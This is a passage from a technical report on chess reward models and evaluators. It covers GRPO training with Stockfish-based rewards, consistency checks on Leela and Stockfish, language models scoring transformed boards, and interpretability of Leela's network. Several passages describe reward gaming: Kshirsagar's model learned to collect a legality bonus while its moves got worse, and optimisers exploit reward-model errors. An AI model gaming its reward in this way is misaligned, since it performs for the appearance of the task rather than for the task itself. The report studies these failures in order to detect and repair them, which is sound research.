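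Hwang and colleagues tested the models on 10,000 held-out puzzles and required every move of the solution. The best results levelled off at 25 to 30 percent, whereas a model rated 1800 solves 66.5 percent. Rewarding moves by their rank instead of their win probability led to similar final results. (As printed, the rank formula gives the best move 0 and the worst move 1, so anyone reproducing it should reverse it.)

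They attribute this to the language models knowing too little chess before training. None of the six versions they examined could correctly write out a position after one to five given moves. The best version chose the better of two moves 53.7 percent of the time, barely above chance. Training two of the models first on 1,000 examples of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 did not raise the performance ceiling, and it made Llama's result worse.

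Errors in the reward network probably do not explain the plateau by themselves. The network solves 95.4 percent of puzzles, far above the level where the language models stopped. Two of the three models also failed to learn from the reward that counted only the published solution, which did not depend on the network. Shang and colleagues' theory suggests that graded rewards can trap a player on decent moves, but it assumes that the player sometimes finds the best one. A model that almost never finds it gets little to learn from in a short run.

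Hwang and colleagues report the network's rating and puzzle score, but not its error on the moves that the language models chose. Without that error, we can't tell how much of the rising reward reflected better moves by Stockfish's standard. The puzzle results level off without a general collapse, so they show no clear sign of proxy failure, but 150 steps is a fairly mild test.

GRPO can enlarge small reward errors. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers choose a move that scores 62 and four choose one that scores 60, the two moves have advantages of +1 and −1. They would have the same advantages if they scored 62 and 12. When the language model's answers are about equally good, the direction of training therefore depends on noise in the reward network, and the division makes that noise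 affect training as much as a real difference in quality would. Leaving out groups whose scores differ by less than the network's typical error would reduce this problem, as would dropping the division.

### Stockfish as the reward

Querying the engine directly removes the learned evaluator's error but requires a search for every move. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with two Qwen2.5 models. Its main contribution is a way to make the model try more moves. The prompt lists the allowed moves, and if none of the sampled answers contains Stockfish's best move, the next prompt leaves out the moves already tried. This produced better puzzle results than plain GRPO with the same kind of reward.

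They also compared three rewards based on Stockfish's estimated probabilities of a win, draw and loss: the expected score (a win plus half a draw), the probability of a win alone, and the move's rank. The expected score gave the best learning curve on puzzles. Rewarding only the probability of a win has a weakness in positions like the Penrose position from the start of this report, where White can draw but not win. Even with perfect probabilities, every move would earn 0, so the reward could not teach the player to play for the draw.

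Zhang and colleagues measured play in full games with a separate Stockfish search to depth 20 and plotted the average centipawn loss as training continued, which is close to the stepwise test described above. The loss was lower with their method than with plain GRPO. But Stockfish also supplied the reward, so this test would miss an error that survives a deeper search, such as a misjudged fortress. Training on a fixed set of positions gave better puzzle results, while training on positions from games against an engine led to better play in full games.

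Using the engine's own scores does not stop a model from exploiting the reward if the rest of the reward is badly designed. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with rewards from Stockfish at depth 12. An early version of the reward added a term for legal moves to a term for good ones. The model learned to earn the legality reward, and its moves became worse than they were before reinforcement learning. The fault was in adding the two terms, since Stockfish had scored the moves as intended.

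The replacement gave −1 for an illegal move or a false claim of checkmate, and otherwise

exp(−centipawn loss / 120)

so the best move earns 1 and a loss of 120 centipawns earns 0.37. With this reward, legal moves rose from 38 to 52 percent of 100 test positions. Agreement with Stockfish's top move hardly changed, at 9 percent before and 10 percent after. A second version of the model, which did some of its reasoning without words, reached 61 percent legal moves and 9 percent agreement. A test of 100 positions would miss a small improvement, but there was clearly no large one.

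Kshirsagar credits the improvement to making legality a condition instead of a bonus. But the new reward is mathematically the same as −1, plus a bonus of 1 and a quality score if the move is legal. GRPO ignores added constants, so the reward is still the sum of a legality bonus and a quality score. The improvement may therefore have come from different weights or a different measure of quality, unless the old reward also gave quality points to illegal moves. The formula also has the usual drawback of centipawns, since a drop from 1000 to 700 earns the same 0.08 as a drop from 0 to −300.

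### A sweep for an engine-trained reward model

Zhang and Kshirsagar put no learned evaluator between the engine and the player, and Hwang and colleagues used one but did not plot its scores beside the engine's. The most direct test of this report's subject would be to train a reward model on engine rankings, optimise against it in increasing steps, and use the engine to judge the results.

The first part would take little work because ChessBench's test set already has a Stockfish score for every legal move in over 60,000 positions. A researcher could draw 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 legal moves at random from each position, select the one the reward model scores highest, and compare that score with Stockfish's. A longer search on a sample of the selected moves would show how much of the gap comes from noise in the labels. If the reward model was trained only on rankings, its scores would first need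 to be converted to win percentages using a separate set of positions.

Random legal moves are a mild test, because few positions have more than a few dozen legal moves. The second part would train a player on the reward model's scores and save a copy after 100, 200, 400 steps and so on. Stockfish would score each copy's moves on held-out positions, using more search than it did for the labels. A control player would train for the same number of steps on Stockfish's own scores. If both players stop improving at the same level, the limit probably lies in the player or the training method. If only the first player stops improving or gets worse, the reward model is the likely cause.

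## Tracing a disagreement to its cause

When a learned evaluator and its reference rank different moves first, the reference may be wrong, or the model may have one of several faults that need different repairs. A single disagreement often has more than one plausible explanation, so a group of them is easier to diagnose, such as all the test positions where the model's regret is over 20 points.

### Six checks

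| Possible cause | Check | Result that confirms it | Result that excludes it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the reference | Rescore both moves with a much longer search | The preferred move changes | The gap keeps its sign and most of its size | Relabel with a larger budget |
| Labels that merge different outcomes | Compare the stored labels of the two moves | They are equal, but one outcome is better | They clearly differ | Store the missing distinction |
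| Information missing from the input | Look for identical inputs with different correct answers | Such inputs exist, and the errors involve them | The input always determines the answer | Add the information to the input and the labels |
| Too few similar training positions | Add similar positions, retrain, and test on others of the same kind | The error falls by more than it does after adding ordinary positions | It doesn't | Add more of them |
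| Too small a network | Train a larger one on the same data | The error falls on both training and new positions | The small network already fits its training positions | Use a larger or deeper network |
| Selection by an optimiser | Compare the error on selected moves with the error on random moves from the same positions | It is much higher on the selected moves | It is about the same | Limit the optimisation, or train on the selected moves and attack again |

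Label noise is the first cause to check because bad labels are much more common among large disagreements than in the dataset as a whole. Suppose 1 percent of the labels are wrong by more than 20 points, and the model is wrong by that much in another 1 percent of positions. About half of the large disagreements are then due to bad labels. A longer search will not correct a misjudged fortress, so some of the disagreements that remain after one should be checked with a second engine.

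A researcher can also test for noise by retraining on better labels. When Ruoss and colleagues retrained their small network on labels from searches ten times as long, it solved 83.3 percent of puzzles instead of 84.0, so noise of that kind was not limiting its accuracy.

Errors on new positions can come from too little data or too small a network. A network with too little data still fits its training positions well, while one that is too small makes errors on those too. In ChessBench, networks with 7 million parameters or more started to overfit when they trained on only 10,000 games, but this disappeared with 100,000 games or more. On the full dataset, larger networks had lower error on both training and test positions, so capacity was still a limit. The gains were shrinking, however, as going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 Elo and going from 136 to 270 million added 40, with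 a margin of error of about 16 points on each rating.

Depth also affects what a network can compute. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed, and their networks solved 54.7 percent of puzzles with 2 layers, 40.5 percent with 4, 79.5 percent with 8, 81.3 percent with 16 and 79.5 percent with 32. The drop at 4 layers is hard to explain except as a bad training run, so a capacity check should include several training runs at each size, with different random seeds.

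Even a very large dataset can have too few positions of one kind. The 9-million-parameter network had a Lichess rating of 2054 in standard chess but only 1539 in Chess960, mostly against programs. The two ratings are on separate scales, but a drop this large suggests that the shuffled starting positions were a problem. A researcher could test this by adding 100,000 labelled Chess960 positions to the training data and measuring regret on other Chess960 positions. A control network trained with 100,000 extra ordinary positions instead would separate the effect of the new kind of position from that of more training.

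Repeating the checks after each repair is useful because several causes can be present at once. It is especially useful when the cause is selection by an optimiser, because a new attack may defeat a model that resists the old one, as in Go.

### Two failures in ChessBench

Ruoss and colleagues' networks sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. In one game against a human rated 2145, the smallest of their three main networks could have forced mate in three moves by giving check with a knight on h6. It gave check on d6 instead, which forced mate in five.

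The disagreement comes from the labels, because every forced mate has the label 100. Noise is not the cause, since a longer search would confirm both mates. Very large advantages have a similar problem, because the highest of the 128 bins covers every score above about 1,300 centipawns.

Giving mates of different lengths different labels on the same scale would hardly help. If mate in three were labelled 99.97 and mate in five 99.95, the difference would be far smaller than the network's usual error. A second output that predicts the number of moves to mate would keep the distinction large enough to learn. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move in clearly won positions instead of retraining the network, so the network's results there partly reflect Stockfish's play.

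The network also missed draws by threefold repetition, which occur when the same position arises three times. Its input leaves out the earlier moves, so the inputs for the first and third occurrences can be identical except for the move counters, even though the game ends only at the third. More training data or a larger network would not solve this, because the necessary information is missing from the input.

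The researchers corrected this by setting the score of any move that would complete a repetition to 50 percent, so the network avoided the draw when it was ahead and took it when it was behind. This correction covers only the next move, so the opponent can still force a repetition later. A full repair would add to the input a count of how many times the position had already occurred. It would also need new labels, because Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicate boards and labelled each remaining one without regard to the game it came from.

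### Why the network is rated 2895 against humans and 2299 against bots

The largest network's Lichess rating was 596 points higher against humans than against bots. It played 174 games against humans and 228 against bots, which gives each rating a margin of error of roughly 50 points, so chance cannot explain the difference. The researchers used the network's rating against bots to set the scale of their own tournament, so its rating of 2299 there does not independently confirm the lower Lichess rating.

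Ruoss and colleagues did not test the three explanations introduced earlier, but data from the games could separate them:

| Explanation | Data needed | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots don't resign | All games in which the network reached a win percentage of 99 by Stockfish's evaluation | The network wins far fewer of these games against bots | It wins nearly all of them against both |
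| The rating scales differ | Ratings of several other programs against both groups | All of them are rated about 600 points higher against humans | The others' ratings are much closer together |
| Bots punish more mistakes | Every network move that loses over 20 points, and the opponent's reply | The network blunders equally often, but bots punish it more | Both groups punish it equally often |

The first explanation probably accounts for only a small part of the gap. Against bots rated 2299, a player with the same rating scores 50 percent, and one rated 2895 scores about 97 percent. For the first explanation to account for the whole gap, about 47 of the 50 points that the network drops in 100 such games would have to come from games it was already winning. But most of its losses to bots came from a single tactical blunder, as noted earlier. The Stockfish workaround should also have prevented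 many of the failures to finish a won game.

The second explanation is plausible because humans and bots rarely play each other. The published ratings can't show whether it is correct, since only the largest network has a separate rating against humans. The test should include a program that searches ahead and has a rating near 2299 against bots. If all the programs played without search, they might all gain points against humans because they make similar blunders.

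Comments from the strong players who reviewed the games favour the third explanation. The players describe an aggressive style that sets opponents difficult problems, even with moves that are not objectively best. In one game against a human, the network sacrificed a piece to expose the king. Stockfish rates the sacrifice as unsound, but the opponent did not find the right defence and blundered six moves later. In a loss to a bot, the network captured a pawn on h3 with a bishop, and the opponent trapped the bishop by moving a pawn to g4.

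These examples were selected, so they don't show how often each kind of opponent punishes a mistake. A fair count would match humans and bots by the average win percentage they give up per move, since the test can't rely on the two rating scales. A more direct experiment would have bots play on from the positions after the network's blunders in human games. If the bots won many games that the humans lost, that would strongly support the explanation and show how much of the gap it explains.

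### Checks that need no ground truth

The correct answer was obvious in the two ChessBench failures, but in most positions nobody knows the exact value. Some pairs of positions must nevertheless have matching values. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* uses four such relations:

- **Swapped colours.** As described earlier, this leaves the value for the player to move unchanged.
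- **Forced moves.** If there is only one legal move, playing it cannot change the expected result.
- **Recommended moves.** Playing the move that the engine considers best should hardly change the engine's evaluation.
- **Turned or reflected boards.** If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, any rotation or reflection of the board leaves the value unchanged.

If two positions must have the same value and their scores differ by *d* points, at least one score is wrong by at least *d*/2 points. For example, if a model gives a position a win percentage of 70 and its colour-swapped twin 40, at least one score is off by 15 points or more, whatever the true value is.

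For an evaluator like the ChessBench network, which scores a move *a* in position *s*, the check on forced and recommended moves takes this form:

Q(s, a) = 100 − max Q(s′, b), taken over all replies b

Here *s′* is the position after the move, and the subtraction is needed because it is now the opponent's turn. This test does not work for an evaluator trained only on rankings within positions, because its scores in different positions may have different offsets. The researcher can still use the colour-swap test on such an evaluator by comparing the gaps between corresponding moves instead of the scores.

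If the model fails this check but the reference gives both boards the same score, the fault is in the model. Adding swapped copies of the boards to its training data may fix this. Averaging the model's scores for the two boards guarantees that they are consistent. It also reduces errors that are independent on the two boards, but not an error they share.

### Failure rates of Leela and Stockfish

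The checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games, and the rotation and reflection checks used 200,000 randomly generated positions without pawns. Leela searched 400 nodes and Stockfish 15.1, with its neural network, searched about 81,000, which made the two equally strong in a match. The table converts the study's −1 to 1 scale to points of win percentage.

| Check | Leela: over 5 points | Leela: over 25 points | Stockfish: over 5 points | Stockfish: over 25 points |
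|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned or reflected board | 6.1% | 0.09% | 5.6% | 1.8% |
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.03% | 15.8% | 1.1% |
| Forced move | 0.4% | 0.01% | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| Swapped colours | 0.07% | under 0.01% | 15.3% | 0.9% |

The two engines' rates are not directly comparable, because Stockfish's converted scores reach 0 or 100 much sooner. Leela's rate for swapped colours is probably very low because it scores every position from the point of view of the player to move, so the two boards may give its network almost the same input. If the design guarantees a low rate, that rate is not evidence that Leela evaluates positions well.

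Some of the large failures were real mistakes. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to 0 because the move let White force mate.

Search removes many inconsistencies. With a single node, which is effectively no search, Leela's evaluation shifted by more than 5 points after 32.9 percent of its recommended moves and by more than 25 points after 3.2 percent. With 3,200 nodes, shifts of more than 5 points followed only 0.5 percent of recommended moves, and shifts of more than 25 points followed under 0.01 percent. An evaluator that plays without search should therefore be tested without it.

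Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation was more consistent than its neural network on most of the checks, but it searched about 4.1 million nodes. When the researchers cut it to 81,000 nodes, it failed about as often as the neural network on most checks and much more often on turned and reflected boards. Most of the difference therefore came from the extra search. *Beyond Accuracy* describes two other studies of Stockfish with a similar result. Méndez and colleagues found inconsistencies for every relation they tested on more than 40,000 positions. Martin and colleagues reproduced these at a depth of 10 plies but found the engine much more consistent when it searched deeper.

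Testing random positions is an inefficient way to find the worst failures. In another experiment, the researchers used a genetic algorithm to repeatedly alter and recombine the positions where Leela was least consistent. It found differences of more than 25 points in 0.2 to 0.5 percent of positions, compared with 0.05 percent in a random search of the same size. A low failure rate on random positions is therefore weak evidence of how the evaluator will perform against an optimiser.

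### Language models on turned boards

*Beyond Accuracy*, which first appeared in December 2025, used board transformations to test six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models scored 500 pairs of positions for each transformation. A pair counted as consistent if the two scores were within 300 centipawns, allowing for the change of sign after a colour swap. The models usually received the positions in FEN, a standard text format that lists the pieces row by row.

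All six models failed when the researchers turned pawnless boards by 180 degrees. Between 1.6 and 10.6 percent of the pairs were consistent, depending on the model. Many answers showed that the model had misread the board. The models declined to score 1,367 of the turned positions, compared with only 355 of the same positions before the turn. Of those 1,367 answers, 1,324 called the position illegal or impossible, and 818 said that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour.

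The likely cause is a lack of similar training data. In 444 of the 500 turned positions, the white king was on one of the two rows where Black normally starts, which is rare in published games. But the positions were already strange before the turn, because the researchers had made random moves and then removed all the pawns. In 223 pairs, the turn also removed a right to castle, so the two positions in each of those pairs were only approximately equal. Repeating the test on pawnless endings from real games would show how much the turn itself matters.

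The models did better when the researchers described a position in words instead of FEN. Between 54.2 and 97.4 percent of these pairs were consistent. Both versions contain the same information, so this test helps to distinguish problems with the format from problems with the position. Repeated calls would make the test clearer, since the researchers requested each score only once and some of the differences may be random.

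The study also shows how an average can hide failures. The average difference on turned boards included only pairs with two ordinary scores, leaving out refusals and claims of forced mate. GPT-5.1 had the largest average, 2,531 centipawns over 366 pairs, while DeepSeek Chat averaged 997 over only 32 pairs. Yet GPT-5.1 was slightly more consistent over all 500 pairs, with 2.8 percent consistent compared with 1.6 percent for DeepSeek Chat. A report should therefore give the outcome of every pair as well as the average.

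A consistent evaluator can still be wrong. One that gives every position a win percentage of 50 passes all four checks. The toy engine that counts material is also perfectly consistent under swapped colours, rotations and reflections. It gives the Penrose position and its colour-swapped version the same losing score, although both are draws.

### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

The checks so far treat the model as a black box. Looking inside the network can show whether it failed to find the right answer or found it but gave a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied this in Leela's network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. The network has 15 layers and, like AlphaZero's, separate outputs for moves and values.

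They used the logit lens, a technique that shows which move the network would choose if it stopped after a given layer. They switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed the intermediate result to the move output. Playing strength rose from 609 Elo after the first layer to 1,082 after the eleventh and 2,268 after the last.

On some puzzles, the network's output was the right move after an earlier layer but not at the end. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these, which they call "forgotten puzzles". The solution involves a sacrifice (giving up material for a later gain) in 87.3 percent of them and ends in checkmate in nearly half. In 68.3 percent, the network's final choice was a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

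In 97.0 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the value output predicted a better result after the correct move than after the move the network chose. The network would therefore fail every one of these puzzles in a test of its moves but pass almost all of them in a test of its values.

The figure comes from comparing only two moves, so the value output might still prefer a third move to the correct one. Sandmann and colleagues also kept only puzzles where the network found the rest of the solution once the first move was played, so the value output is probably less accurate on missed puzzles in general.

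Ruoss and colleagues' results for complete puzzle sets show the same pattern. Without search, Leela solved 88.6 percent of puzzles when it used the move output and 95.9 percent when it chose the move with the best value. For AlphaZero, the figures were 56.1 and 82.0 percent. Choosing by value is slower because the program has to evaluate the position after every legal move. In the opening positions that Ruoss and colleagues timed, Leela took 117 milliseconds to choose by value and 4 milliseconds with the move output.

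Values and moves therefore need separate tests whenever a model produces them separately, as a network with two outputs does, or a language model that gives both an evaluation and a move. ChessBench's action-value network doesn't need separate tests, because it always plays the move it scores highest. If only the moves are wrong, the program can choose moves by value or add a short search. A model with correct moves but wrong values, as in some of AlphaZero's noughts-and-crosses positions, may still play well, but it should not be used as a reward or to evaluate positions for a search.

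To explain the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues then confirmed that the network still represents moves further ahead in a line in them, as earlier work had found it does. One attention head, a component that passes information between squares, links the target square of the third move to that of the first. In 61.6 percent of the forgotten puzzles, switching off this link affected the correct move more than switching off the head's other 4,095 links. The network had evidently calculated ahead, so neither a lack of capacity nor missing information explains these errors.

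The training target did not cause the failures either. Sandmann and colleagues ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that Leela's move output learns to imitate. The correct move received 93.1 percent of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. These positions probably never came up in training, but if they had, the target would have favoured the solution.

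Their explanation is that the last layers favor safe moves, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these. To test it, they shifted the activations in the second-last layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had missed and missed 129 that it had solved. Shifts in random directions helped much less. The experiment supports the explanation, although it covers only one network and relies on Stockfish 8's hand-written measures of threats and king safety.

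The same shift might be a poor fix for ordinary games, because puzzles favour sacrifices and the final layer makes the network about 600 Elo stronger overall. Adding more positions with sound sacrifices to the training data would be safer, but Sandmann and colleagues did not test this.
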